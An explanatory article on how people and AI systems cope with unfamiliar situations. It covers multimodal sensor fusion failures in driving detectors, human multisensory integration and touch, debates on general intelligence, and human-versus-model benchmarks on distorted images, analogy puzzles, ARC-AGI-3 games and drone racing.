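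*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (November 2026) reviews these cases and calls the problem a "standing hazard" of imitation learning. According to its review, each case has needed its own fix, and nobody has shown that any of these fixes works in another case. The general remedy is to let the machine act and have an expert correct it, which is expensive and, for a car, dangerous. Some researchers dispute the diagnosis and attribute the failures to the machine's own actions leading it into situations the expert never recorded. Either way, the machine fails because it has left its training distribution, and an extra input has made that easier.

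### One input crowding out another

A network with more inputs sometimes does worse even on familiar data. In *What Makes Training Multi-modal Classification Networks Hard?*, Wang, Tran and Feiszli (2019) trained networks to recognise 400 kinds of human action in short videos. A network that used only the pictures was right 72.6% of the time. Adding sound lowered this to 71.4%. Adding both sound and optical flow, a record of how things move between frames, lowered it to 70.0%.

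Wang and colleagues found that the larger network overfitted, learning details of the training videos that did not carry over to new ones, although in principle it could have matched the smaller network by ignoring the extra inputs. The inputs also overfitted at different speeds, with sound the fastest, so no single training schedule suited them all. Their remedy, Gradient-Blending, measures how quickly each input overfits and adjusts its contribution to training. This raised the accuracy with pictures and sound to 75.8%, better than with pictures alone, which showed that the sound was useful.

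Later work found a second cause. *Modality Competition* (2022) proves mathematically that joint training can leave a network with good features for only some of its inputs. In an example from *AIM* (2025), a network trained on both sound and pictures learned about as much from sound as a sound-only network, but much less from pictures than a picture-only network. An earlier balancing method had improved the use of pictures but made the use of sound somewhat worse, which *AIM* is designed to avoid. Such methods act during training, and *Unbiased Dynamic Multimodal Fusion* (2026) argues that they don't correct how much the finished network depends on each input.

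That dependence matters if an input disappears. Sui, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Modalities Always Help?*, trained networks on text and images together, then took the images away. In 26 of 27 combinations of network and data set, these networks did worse on text alone than networks trained only on text. Losing the images lowered scores by 4.7 points on average, on a 100-point scale, and by 20.3 at worst. The losses tended to be larger in designs that mix the two inputs more thoroughly. The same thing happens with cameras and lidar in cars.

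*Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test of unfamiliar settings in general, using 7,402 trained networks. In one task, networks learned to recognise actions performed by two of three kinds of figure (humans, animals and cartoon characters) and were then tested on the third. With ordinary training, adding optical flow to video and sound lowered accuracy from 68.9% to 67.9%. In another task, set in an unfamiliar kitchen, networks using all three inputs were as accurate as those using the best two, at about 63%. Some specialised training methods gained up to 3.4 percentage points from the third input in the kitchen task.

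These differences are small compared with the effect of familiarity. Networks that had trained on the third kind of figure reached 91.7% with all three inputs, almost 24 points more than those that hadn't. For these tasks, a third input was a poor substitute for relevant training data. However, optical flow is computed from the video, so it adds less new information than radar adds to a camera.

### Taking sensors away from a car

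Tests on driving data mostly concern sensory shift. Researchers remove a sensor or corrupt its signals, while the street scenes remain ordinary. The usual score is mean average precision (mAP), given here on a scale from 0 to 100, which rewards a system for locating objects correctly and penalises false detections.

In *SB-BEVFusion*, Essl, Moscati and colleagues (2026) compared three networks that detect objects using cameras and lidar. BEVFusion is a widely used design that converts both signals into a shared map seen from above. The other two, UniBEV and the researchers' own SB-BEVFusion, are designed to work when a sensor is missing. All three used the nuScenes driving dataset.

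| mAP | Both sensors | Lidar only | Camera only |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion | 66.9 | 56.4 | 1.1 |
| UniBEV | 64.2 | 58.2 | 35.0 |
| SB-BEVFusion | 67.4 | 64.5 | 20.0 |

Without lidar, BEVFusion detects almost nothing, even when its cameras are working. UniBEV's score of 35.0 shows that the camera images contain much more information than BEVFusion extracts. A car using BEVFusion has two kinds of sensor but very little redundancy, because its cameras are nearly useless without lidar.

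Other camera-lidar detectors have the same problem as BEVFusion. *Repair Before You Fuse* (Thai, Ly and colleagues, 2026) collects results for several of them. When the lidar stopped, TransFusion's score fell from 66.9 to 0 and SparseFusion's from 71.0 to 0.

A system that combines cameras with other sensors can also perform worse after losing its cameras than one that never had them. In *What Really Matters for Robust Multi-Sensor HD Map Construction?*, Hao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested two networks, HIMap and MapTR, that draw lane lines, kerbs and crossings from sensor data. HIMap scored 74.3 with cameras and lidar, but only about 47 (63% of that) when the cameras failed. A version trained on lidar alone scored 64.3. MapTR fell to about 49 without its cameras, compared with 55.6 for its lidar-only version.

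A badly degraded second sensor does not always hurt performance. *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion* (2025) describes scenes with 90% of the lidar's view blocked. With clear camera images, BEVFusion still detected objects better than a lidar-only system. Extra sensors can therefore help or harm the same network, depending on which sensor fails and how completely.

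Even moving a sensor can create an unfamiliar situation. *The RoboSense Challenge* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports on a 2025 competition with 143 registered teams. One task was to detect objects using lidars mounted in positions not used in training. The organisers' starting system scored 60.5 and the winner 78.4. In another task, vision-language models answered questions about driving scenes, with some of the camera images corrupted. The starting system scored 43.5 out of 100, and the winner scored 61.0 after training that included corrupted images. The runner-up reached 58.6 with a much larger model and careful instructions for each type of question. These results show that better training and better models can raise scores substantially without new hardware, though the competition did not compare systems with more and fewer sensors.

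### Training for broken sensors

The simplest remedy is modality dropout, which hides some of the sensors at random during training so that the network learns to work without them. Hao and colleagues found that with dropout, HIMap kept 87% of its score after a camera failure, up from 63%. That left it with a score of about 65, level with the lidar-only version, so losing the camera no longer made the system worse than one built without a camera.

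A network trained with dropout has already encountered missing sensors, so a fairer test is a fault that its training did not include. Dropout did less well on these faults. In fog, HIMap kept 76% of its score without dropout and 71% with it. When the camera and lidar were misaligned, the share fell from 77% to 72% with dropout, though in snow it rose slightly, from 24% to 27%. Combining dropout with other changes to the training data and the network gave better results, including 93% after a camera failure and 77% in fog, but HIMap still handled misalignment worse than it had originally.

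*MambaFusion* (2026) also used dropout, hiding sensors with a probability of 15%. The network kept 85% of its mAP without cameras and 67% without lidar. Essl and colleagues trained SB-BEVFusion on every example three times, once with both sensors and once with each sensor alone, which explains its scores in the table. They then tested it on five kinds of corruption that were not in this training, such as fog and motion blur. SB-BEVFusion kept 76.8% of its normal performance on a broader detection score, compared with 74.9% for BEVFusion, a much smaller gain than the training gave when a sensor was missing.

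Other training methods try to make each input useful on its own. *MER-DG* (2026) tested one on video and sound from kitchens, adding noise or removing an input only after training. The network lost less accuracy than an ordinarily trained one in every condition. However, the noise was artificial and was added to the network's internal features, so it may not resemble the effect of a dirty lens.

Reliability estimation means continually estimating how far to trust each sensor. In the example with the reflection, a system that recognised the bad radar reading could cut the radar's weight from 0.8 to zero and return to the camera's error of 2 m. A detector called MoME does something like this by sending each possible object to one of three expert sub-networks, for camera, lidar or both. In tests by Thai and colleagues, it scored 42.4 when the lidar stopped, while TransFusion and SparseFusion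 scored 0. But when the lidar kept running and picked up the kind of interference other lidars cause, MoME's score fell from 71.2 to 10.8. Presumably it had learned to recognise when the lidar signal was missing but not when it was false.

*MuteBench* (2026) gives another reason for caution about expert sub-networks. In its tests, mostly on medical and wearable sensors, designs that use them lost the most accuracy in 16 of 18 comparisons with missing inputs. Network size made almost no difference.

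Thai and colleagues instead add small networks that correct the camera and lidar features before an existing detector combines them. On one detector, this raised the average score over 20 kinds of corruption from 73.7 to 77.0, and the score in snow from 34.6 to 54.7. Training used 12 kinds of image corruption at the milder strengths, so some of the test conditions were familiar. With MoME, the average rose less, from 62.2 to 63.2, and the score under lidar interference rose only to 16.3. The networks did not help when a sensor had stopped completely.

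Consistency checks compare the sensors with each other, so in principle they don't need examples of each fault. In the reflection example, the camera measured 52 m and the radar 59 m. With the sensors' usual errors, such readings typically differ by about 2.2 m, so a 7 m gap is more than three times the normal size and a good reason to suspect that something is wrong. But the check doesn't identify the faulty sensor. Zhou and colleagues suggest also predicting the scene from the previous moments and distrusting the sensor whose reading is further from the prediction. They expect this sort of check to handle new faults better than a detector trained on known ones, but they have not tested it, and they call for future tests on faults left out of training.

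The check also can detect an error only if the sensors' readings differ. If the same reflection delayed both a radar and a lidar pulse, the two sensors might give the same wrong distance.

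## What does human perception bring to an unfamiliar situation?

Miller pointed out in reply to Karpathy that people do not rely on sight alone. They have far more touch sensors than current robots. They also combine and check their senses in ways that would help with several of the sensor failures in the laboratory tests.

### Counting the sensors

*Tactile innervation densities across the whole body* (Corniani and Saal, 2020) estimates that about 230,000 nerve fibres (plausibly 200,000 to 270,000) carry touch signals from a young adult's skin. People lose 5 to 8% of these fibres with each later decade. The palm side of each hand has about 17,000 and the sole of each foot about 4,000. These figures exclude the fibres for pain and temperature.

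A little over half of the touch fibres in the palm respond only while pressure on the skin is changing, as when a wet glass starts to slip. The rest keep responding for as long as the pressure lasts.

Each eye has about 100 million light receptors, according to the same review, but only about a million fibres lead from the eye to the brain. Each inner ear has about 12,000 hair cells for hearing, and separate balance organs that detect rotation, tilt and acceleration. Sensors in the muscles and tendons measure stretch and pull, so people know where their limbs are without looking. The nose has roughly 400 types of receptor. Other nerves carry signals from inside the body, such as hunger, breathlessness and a racing heart.

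The table compares a person with Waymo's current car and with Figure 03, a humanoid robot that the American company Figure introduced in October 2025.

| | Person | Waymo, sixth generation | Figure 03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sight | 2 eyes | 13 cameras | Cameras in the head and both palms |
| Laser or radio ranging | None | 4 lidars, 6 radars | None announced |
| Hearing | 2 ears | Several microphones | Microphones |
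| Touch | About 230,000 fibres | None announced | Pressure sensors in the fingertips |
| Balance and body position | Inner ear, muscles, tendons | Motion sensors | Motion sensors, joint angles |
| Smell | About 400 receptor types | None announced | None announced |

The kinds of sensor matter more than the number. Waymo's previous car had 29 cameras and five lidars. According to the electric-vehicle news site Electrek, the company then cut the number of cameras, lidars and radars by 42% while claiming better resolution and range. The car measures distance directly, which a person cannot do beyond arm's reach, but it has nothing like skin. That hardly matters on a motorway, but it probably matters a lot for getting a lemon out of a zipped lunch bag.

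### Weighing sight against touch

Inverse-variance weighting, the rule for combining a camera and a radar, also describes how people combine sight and touch. Ernst and Banks (2002) tested this in *Humans integrate visual and haptic information in a statistically optimal fashion*. Four volunteers judged the height of a raised bar, about 55 mm, by looking at it, gripping it between finger and thumb, or doing both. The bar was simulated with a three-dimensional image made of dots and two motorised devices that pushed back against the volunteers' fingers. The researchers could therefore make the bar look up to 6 mm taller or shorter than it felt, and none of the volunteers noticed. They could also make the image less reliable by shifting its dots randomly in depth.

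The researchers first measured each sense alone. The volunteers could usually tell two bars apart by touch if their heights differed by about 8.5%. They needed a difference of only 4% by sight when the image was clear, but 20% when it was noisiest. Based on these figures, the best weight for sight is about 0.82 with the clear image and 0.15 with the noisiest. When the volunteers used both senses, their judgements closely followed the predicted weights, and they were about as precise as the two senses together allow.

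The volunteers also adjusted quickly. The noise level changed randomly between trials and each bar appeared for only a second, so they must have set the weights within that second. Nobody told them whether their answers were right. They had probably never seen a bar made of jittering dots before, so this is a small example of people handling a sensory shift without training for it. By contrast, the camera and radar that kept their old weights in fog did worse than the radar alone.

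Ernst and Banks suggest a way for the brain to do this without calculating any weights. Suppose each neuron responds most strongly to one height. A clear image produces a sharp peak of activity around one height, while a noisy one spreads the activity over many. If the brain multiplies the pattern from sight by the pattern from touch, the sharper pattern automatically has more influence on the result.

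Favoring the sharper signal works only if bad signals are also imprecise. The stray reflection that added 10 m to the radar's reading was precise but wrong, so this rule would favor it. Ernst and Banks point out that sight and touch never differed by more than 11% in their experiment, and that people might discount one sense if the gap were larger.

### Deciding whether two signals belong together

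Before merging two signals, it helps to know whether they come from the same thing. A ventriloquist's audience hears the voice coming from the puppet because the puppet's mouth moves in time with the words. If the puppet sat on the far side of the stage, the illusion would weaken. Körding, Beierholm and colleagues (2007), in *Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception*, turned this into a mathematical model. The probability that two signals share a cause is

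P(one cause | signals) = pL₁ / (pL₁ + (1 − p)L₂)

Here p is the probability of a shared cause before the signals arrive, L₁ is how likely these signals would be if they had one cause, and L₂ is how likely they would be if they had two. The model computes one estimate with the signals merged and another with them kept separate, then averages the two, weighted by the resulting probability of a shared cause.

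To test the model, the researchers played short bursts of noise to 19 students while flashing patterns on a screen. Each sound and each flash came from one of five positions spread over 20 degrees, and the students pressed keys to show where they thought each had been. The model explained 97% of the variation in their answers, while a model that always merges the two signals explained only 56%. A model that never merges them fitted much better than the always-merging model, but still clearly worse than the full model. The students therefore seem to have been cautious about merging. The best-fitting value of p was only 0.28.

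This matters when one sense is misleading, as the radar example shows. The camera still reads 52 m, and the two sensors have the same typical errors as before. Suppose, using invented figures, that the radar echo comes from the car nine times out of ten and that a stray echo is equally likely to appear anywhere over a range of 100 m. If the echo does not come from the car, the best estimate is the camera's 52 m.

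| Radar reading | Chance that the echo is from the car | Estimate if always merged | Estimate with causal inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 m | 98% | 49.6 m | 49.6 m |
| 59 m | 54% | 57.6 m | 55.0 m |
| 69 m | Almost 0 | 65.6 m | 52.0 m |

A system that uses causal inference, unlike one that uses fixed weights, is almost unharmed by a very large radar error, because it stops attributing the echo to the car. Moderate errors are more dangerous because the radar reading is still plausible enough for the system to use, and it distorts the estimate.

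Rohe and Noppeney (2015) found signs of the same steps in a brain-imaging study, *Cortical Hierarchies Perform Bayesian Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception*. The areas for sight and hearing represented separate locations, a later area represented a merged location, and only a third area took account of whether the signals shared a cause. A brain that keeps the separate estimates can return to them, whereas BEVFusion, which detected almost nothing without its lidar, had no good camera-only estimate to use.

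Engineers can program this rule into a machine, so it is not a permanent human advantage. The rule fails when unrelated signals happen to agree, which is how ventriloquism works. It also covers only where things are, not what they mean.

### Moving, touching and asking

People usually act to get more useful signals than the ones they happen to receive. Researchers call this active perception. A driver puzzled by the cones can slow down, lean forward to see past a van, or wind down the window and ask a worker which way to go. Asking is particularly valuable for semantic novelty, because the worker knows what the cones mean.

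Movement also helps people correct their senses. In 1958 the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein asked people to watch one of their hands through a prism that shifted the view sideways. Some moved the arm themselves, some let the apparatus move it, and some kept it still. After a few minutes, the researchers tested how accurately the participants could mark a target's position without seeing their hand. Those who had moved the arm themselves had largely adjusted their aim to the shifted view, while the others had adjusted little or not at all. Later experiments found that people can adapt without active movement if they get clear information about their errors, so active movement may not be essential.

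Prism glasses shift what a person sees without changing anything else. Organisers of the 2025 robotics competition set a similar task by moving the lidars to new positions on the car. The teams had to redesign and retrain their detectors, whereas a person wearing prism glasses adapts within minutes by reaching for things and missing. But the prism's error is simple to correct because everything shifts by about the same amount.

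### Does a robot need human touch?

In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), the roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that humanoid companies are collecting the wrong data. At the time, Figure and Tesla planned to train their robots largely on videos of people doing manual work. Brooks objects that such videos show how hands move but not what they feel or how hard they press.

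Brooks starts from the successes of machine learning in speech, images and text. In each case, he says, engineers first put the data into a form that suited the task. For speech, they split the sound into short frames and frequency bands, using techniques that telephone engineers had developed to keep whatever a listener needs. Nobody has a comparable way to record, store and replay touch, so a network learning dexterity doesn't get the information that matters. Brooks expects the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away.

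His evidence includes two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, her fingertips are anaesthetised. She repeatedly fails to pick up a match, fumbles with it when she finally does, and takes four times as long.

But she does light it, which is probably the best reply to Brooks. Sight, the feeling in the rest of her hand and the sensors in her muscles were enough to finish the job slowly. A robot that took half a minute to light a match would still be useful. Some housework also needs little touch. Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who notes that a robot can fold towels with a simple pinching grip and a precision of 1 to 3 cm. Brooks also admits that the success of language models surprised him, because he had expected them to need experience of the world beyond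 text.

However, the woman had spent her life handling small objects with normal fingertips, so the video shows that a person can perform the skill without fingertip touch, not that anyone could learn it that way. Figure seems to have accepted part of the criticism, since the robot it introduced a month later has touch sensors in its fingertips.

The match video also shows human redundancy. The woman took four times as long after losing her most useful sensor for the task, while several of the camera-lidar detectors detected almost nothing after losing one sensor. This is one person in one video, and the tasks are very different. Still, few people have practised lighting matches with numb fingers, and she found a new method within seconds by straightening the matches in the box first.

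### Signals from inside the body

Some neuroscientists think machines also lack a more basic aid to reasoning, which is signals about their own internal state. McNulty (2026), in *Why AI needs a “body” to truly understand the world*, reports on a paper by Akila Kadambi and colleagues at two Californian universities and Google DeepMind, who argue that people reason partly with these signals. People must keep their internal state stable to stay alive, so a risky action has consequences they can feel. AI systems have nothing like this built in, and the researchers think this is one reason such systems guess confidently in unfamiliar situations instead of holding back or looking for more information.

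Their example of a missing human skill is recognising a person walking from a cluster of moving dots. People do this easily, but AI systems have mistaken the dots for a constellation. This is weak evidence that the systems fail because they lack a body. Their training data may have included too few such displays, as with the classifier that did badly on patched photographs until it was trained on similar ones.

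The argument about caution is better, but caution doesn't require a body either. Engineers can penalise a network for confident mistakes, or program a car to slow down when its estimates become uncertain. Kadambi and colleagues accept that a machine doesn't need to copy human biology, as long as it has something that does the same job. Their proposal is therefore mainly about what a machine should try to avoid, rather than what it should sense. Internal states such as tiredness and hunger can also make people worse at unfamiliar tasks.

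### What people miss

Human eyes detect only wavelengths between about 380 and 700 nanometres, so they miss the signals that thermal cameras and radar pick up. People see sharply only in the centre of their view, an area about as wide as a thumb at arm's length, so they have to keep moving their eyes to build up a scene. Waymo (2026) says its cameras cover every direction at once and can pick out details in deep shadow even with headlights shining straight at them. Waymo is describing its own product, but at least the first claim follows from where the cameras are.

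People also react slowly. A common estimate is that a driver takes about 1.5 seconds to start braking for something unexpected. At 100 km/h, the car travels about 42 m in that time.

Attention may be the worst limit on human perception in unfamiliar situations. In a 1999 experiment, the psychologists Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris asked people to watch a video of a basketball game and count the passes. About half of them failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through the players. The gorilla was large, in plain view and completely unexpected, but these viewers missed it because they were concentrating on counting. A car's computer processes every camera image even when it is busy with other tasks, so it would not miss the gorilla through distraction, though it may still miss it if its training has not prepared it to detect one.

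Most of these human strengths also take time. People can ask a question, walk round an object or adapt to a prism if they have time to stop, as they usually do in a kitchen. A driver at motorway speed has to act on a first impression, while looking in one direction and with whatever attention is left. The case that people are better equipped than AI is therefore stronger for household tasks than for driving.

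### Is human intelligence general?

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks people overestimate how adaptable they are. On a podcast in December 2025, he argued that human intelligence is highly specialised and seems general to people only because they cannot imagine the problems it cannot handle, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He gave the example of chess, which people play worse than computers because they cannot hold enough possible moves in memory.

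LeCun had given a more mathematical version in 2019, in a clip titled AI Podcast's *Yann LeCun*. Treat each of the million fibres in the optic nerve as either on or off. Recognising something, such as a cat, means answering yes or no to every possible pattern of fibres. With two fibres there are four patterns, and so 2⁴ = 16 different ways of answering. With ten fibres there are 1,024 patterns and 2^1,024 ways, a number with 309 digits. With a million fibres there are 2^1,000,000 patterns and

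2^(2^1,000,000)

ways of answering. (In the clip, LeCun gives the number of ways as two to the power of a million, but that is the number of patterns. The correct figure makes his point stronger.)

A brain can produce only a minute share of all possible ways of answering. Suppose it has 100 trillion connections and each takes 32 bits to describe. Describing the whole brain then takes 3.2 × 10¹⁵ bits, so there are at most 2^(3.2 × 10¹⁵) different brains, each with its own way of answering. With both totals written as powers of 2, the exponent for brains has 16 digits, while the exponent for all possible ways of answering has more than 300,000.

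LeCun adds a thought experiment in which a surgeon scrambles the fibres of a baby's optic nerve. He says the child would never learn to see as well as other people, because the visual cortex mainly connects points that are close together in the image. The prism moved the whole view but kept neighbouring points next to each other, so it did not cause this problem. A simple neural network in which every input connects to every unit would learn as well from scrambled images as from ordinary ones. It is more general than the visual cortex in this respect, but much worse at learning to see from ordinary images.

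Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent. But he argued that brains, like large AI models, are approximately Turing machines, meaning they could in theory learn anything a computer can compute, given enough time, memory and data. He also found it remarkable that brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess.

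Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues (2026) replied in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that what people could learn with unlimited time, memory and attention is irrelevant, because real people have limited amounts of each. This is a fair reply for driving, where a person may have only a few seconds.

LeCun's count shows that nobody is general in the widest sense. But nearly all the functions he counts are patternless lists of yes-or-no answers that no physical device could store, so no driverless car is general in that sense either. We therefore can't use the count to predict whether a person or a car will cope better with an unfamiliar lane closure. That depends on whose specialisation suits the situation, as the no-free-lunch theorem implies.

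Goldfeder and colleagues propose judging an intelligence by how quickly it learns new tasks. They accept that people adapt very well to the kinds of task that mattered in human evolution, such as moving around and handling objects. Using an unfamiliar kitchen is a good match for those abilities. A closed motorway lane is only a partial match, because although the cones are a message from one group of people to another, nothing in human evolution involved reading such a message at 100 km/h.

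## How do people and machines compare on the same unfamiliar test?

Researchers have tested people and machines on the same unfamiliar photographs, puzzles and games, and have raced human drone pilots against autonomous drones. In the photograph and puzzle tests, people and machines get the same information, so extra sensors don't affect the results. In the physical contests, people use their own senses and machines use their own sensors.

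### Distorted photographs

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, compared how well people and neural networks recognise objects in distorted images. They give the example of a person who can recognise a dog through a shower of confetti despite never having been in one. They showed volunteers a photograph for a fifth of a second, followed by a pattern of noise, and asked them to choose one of 16 categories, such as dog, chair or truck. They used the noise to cut short any further processing in the brain, because the networks of the time processed each image in a single pass. Most of the experiments had five or six participants, and together they covered 12 kinds of distortion and 82,880 trials.

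Three well-known networks trained on ordinary photographs did about as well as people when only the colours changed. People did slightly better on images with low contrast and much better on images with noise, blur or rotation. When the noise was strong, one of the networks labelled almost every image a bottle.

The researchers then trained new networks on distorted images. These networks beat people on the distortions they had trained on, but the skill often didn't transfer to other distortions. Salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white, while uniform noise makes every pixel lighter or darker by a random amount. The two look much alike to people, but a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise did no better than guessing on uniform noise.

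Three years later, people had lost most of their lead. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) compared 52 models with 90 people, who completed 85,120 trials on 17 sets of altered images. The best models did better than people on 12 sets. People still did better on the other five, which were sketches, silhouettes, outlines, blurred photographs and "cue conflict" images. A cue conflict image combines the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin, and the shape counts as the right answer. In all five sets, fine texture is missing or misleading, so a viewer has to rely on shape.

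Most of the machines' progress came from more training data, and the design of the network mattered less. The earlier networks had been trained on about a million images, while the large models in the 2021 study had been trained on between 14 million and 940 million. As with ImageNet-C, some of the gain may come from training images that resembled the test. Geirhos and colleagues thought the 400 million captioned images used to train one model, CLIP, probably included plenty of grey or low-contrast pictures but few of the exact distortions.

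The researchers accept that people might also have done better with a longer time limit, since a fifth of a second is only enough for a glance.

### Distortions that were new to both sides

LAION-C, the set of artificial distortions from 2025, deals with both problems. Its distortions hardly ever appear on the web. Its 19 student volunteers had 2.5 seconds to look at each image and another 2 seconds to answer. They practised on other distortions first, so they knew the task but not the test material, and they earned a bonus for high accuracy. Li and colleagues collected 11,400 answers and tested 58 models on the same 16 categories.

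The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over five strengths of each distortion.

| Distortion | Average person | Best person | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph rebuilt from small pictures | 50.8 | 58.0 | 53.6 |
| Shifted strips and colours, like a faulty screen | 71.0 | 78.7 | 78.2 |
| Photograph redrawn in short vertical lines | 43.6 | 55.3 | 58.2 |
| Checkerboard of light and dark squares | 53.1 | 63.4 | 98.6 |
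| Geometric shapes on top | 34.3 | 40.4 | 81.0 |
| Patches of other photographs on top | 29.1 | 35.7 | 53.4 |

The best person scored clearly higher than any model on the mosaics and half a point higher on the faulty-screen images. People also beat every model when the vertical lines were strongest. In every other case, the models matched or beat people, sometimes by a wide margin.

The last column slightly favors machines, because it takes the best of dozens of models for each distortion, while only about six people saw each one. But a single model, EVA-02, beat the average person on all six distortions and the best person on four. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024, averaged 54.1% over the whole test, compared with 47.0% for the average person, but did worse than people on the mosaics and the faulty-screen images. Much stronger general-purpose models have come out since.

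The models won, but Li and colleagues suspect that some of them got the answer from the background, which stayed visible. At the strongest setting, the patches covered about 92% of the object. If the edges of a photograph show water, "boat" is a good guess. The test kept the original backgrounds, so this shortcut could raise a model's score. On a motorway, the same shortcut could cause a car to misidentify a boat on a trailer.

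Still, LAION-C is good evidence that machine vision no longer fails badly almost every time an image looks unlike the training data, as it did in 2018.

### Different mistakes

Two viewers can have the same accuracy and still fail on different images. Researchers measure the overlap with a statistic called error consistency:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of images on which both viewers are right or both are wrong, and p_e is the share expected if their mistakes were unrelated. Suppose a person and a model are each right 80% of the time. By chance, both would be right on 64% of the images and both wrong on 4%, so p_e is 0.68. If they actually agree on 75%, κ is 0.07 / 0.32, or about 0.22. A κ of 1 would mean they failed on exactly the same images.

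On LAION-C, agreement between models and people (κ) never went much above 0.45. The most accurate models were not especially human-like, and Li and colleagues conclude that better scores on such tests now come from less human ways of seeing.

Xu and colleagues studied the errors more closely in 2026, using 31 models and the human answers from the 2021 study. They grouped the images by how difficult people found them and checked whether two viewers gave the same wrong answer. People's mistakes matched other people's better than any model's did. With mild distortions, people tended to fail on the same images and often chose the same wrong category, as if the distortion suggested a particular false answer. Models trained on both images and text came closest to this pattern. Convolutional networks, an older design that builds up an image from small patches, resembled people fairly well under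 mild distortion but hardly at all under strong blur or noise.

People's accuracy also varied less from one kind of distortion to another, whereas a model could do extremely well on one kind and terribly on the next. An engineer who knows only a model's average score therefore can't tell how it will do on an untested distortion, which is a weakness even in a model that beats people overall.

It can also be useful that people and models make different mistakes, because one may be right where the other is wrong. In the example with κ = 0.22, the person and the model are each wrong on 20% of the images, but both are wrong on only 7.5%. Mobileye hoped to get this kind of redundancy from two sets of sensors. A second network may provide less of it, because Geirhos and colleagues, like Gottschalk and colleagues, found that most models make similar mistakes whatever their design. A person is a better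 backup in this respect, if they are looking and have time to act.

### Analogies in a strange alphabet

In a 2024 study, *Can Large Language Models Generalize Analogy Solving Like People Can?*, Claire Stevenson and colleagues gave children, adults and several large language models puzzles such as "If *a b* becomes *a c*, what does *j k* become?" Most people answer *j l*, because the second letter moves one place along the alphabet. The researchers then set the same kind of puzzle in the Greek alphabet, and finally in an invented alphabet of symbols whose order the solver could look up.

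The children and adults easily applied the rule to the new alphabets, while the models did much worse with them than with ordinary letters. No sensor would have helped, because the symbols were already clear. The models seem to have learned something about the order of familiar letters instead of a general rule for moving one place along a list. This is a clear case of compositional novelty, in which a familiar rule is applied to unfamiliar symbols.

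The study fairly represents the models of 2024, but it is out of date for those of late 2026, which have overtaken people on a much harder test.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple video games that come with no instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that tests machine reasoning, launched it in March 2026. The player gets a grid of coloured squares and a few possible actions, and has to find out by trial and error what the actions do, what the goal is and how to reach it. People see the grid as a picture, while models usually receive it as a list of numbers. The games rely only on basic ideas, such as objects and counting. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, states that people can solve all of them.

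The score depends on efficiency as well as success. Under the launch rules, ARC Prize divided the number of actions a person had needed on a first attempt at each level by the number the model took, then squared the result. A model that took twice as many actions as the person got 25% for the level. A model with a total score of 60% may therefore have completed more than 60% of the levels.

When the test came out, the leading general-purpose models scored below 1%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. It scored 99.9% with another harness. ARC Prize also reported that the model used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ARC Prize revised five of its metrics after the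 launch, so some caution about the finer details is sensible.

The newest scores, as given by Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, are higher still.

| Model | Standard harness | Company's own settings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | Not given |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The large difference between the columns comes from memory. With the standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. With the company's settings, it also keeps its earlier reasoning from move to move, and the software condenses long histories so that they still fit. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports the same effect with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no leading model on the official list had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels when its reasoning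 was retained.

Constantin treats the harness as the real source of Astra's score. The standard harness is better for comparing companies because it treats every model the same. But the other harness seems fairer for comparing models with people, because a person playing the game remembers what they were thinking three moves ago, and that doesn't count as outside help. The settings also give the model no information about the games.

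ARC Prize says Astra turned each strange game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track the game and plan moves. This method worked in games that people had designed to be new, and it is much like what Jensen Huang hopes a reasoning car will do on an unfamiliar road.

It is less certain how new the games were to the models. ARC Prize keeps the games used for scoring largely out of public view, but it has published others of the same type, which companies may have used for training. The individual games were new to both the models and the volunteers, but the genre may have been familiar to the volunteers too, since most had presumably played video games.

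A game like this is also far more forgiving than a road. Nothing happens until the player moves, and the player can press a button to find out what it does, whereas a car can't safely drive through a row of cones to find out what they mean. A perfect score also doesn't make a model reliable at everything else. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) says that users have reported failures by the model.

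ARC Prize is working on a harder test, ARC-AGI-4, for early 2027. Faisal reports that it will concentrate on tasks that need new ideas, not just known ones. People may regain their lead on that test, but they could soon lose it again. The winning score in the contest on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of static puzzles, rose from 24% to 91% in a year.

### Racing drones

In 2023, Elia Kaufmann and colleagues at the University of Zurich and Intel reported in *Nature* that Swift, an autonomous racing drone, had raced three human champions through a course of seven square gates. Swift won 15 of the 25 races, and its fastest time was about half a second better than the best human time. It lost four races by hitting the other drone, four by hitting a gate and only two by flying too slowly.

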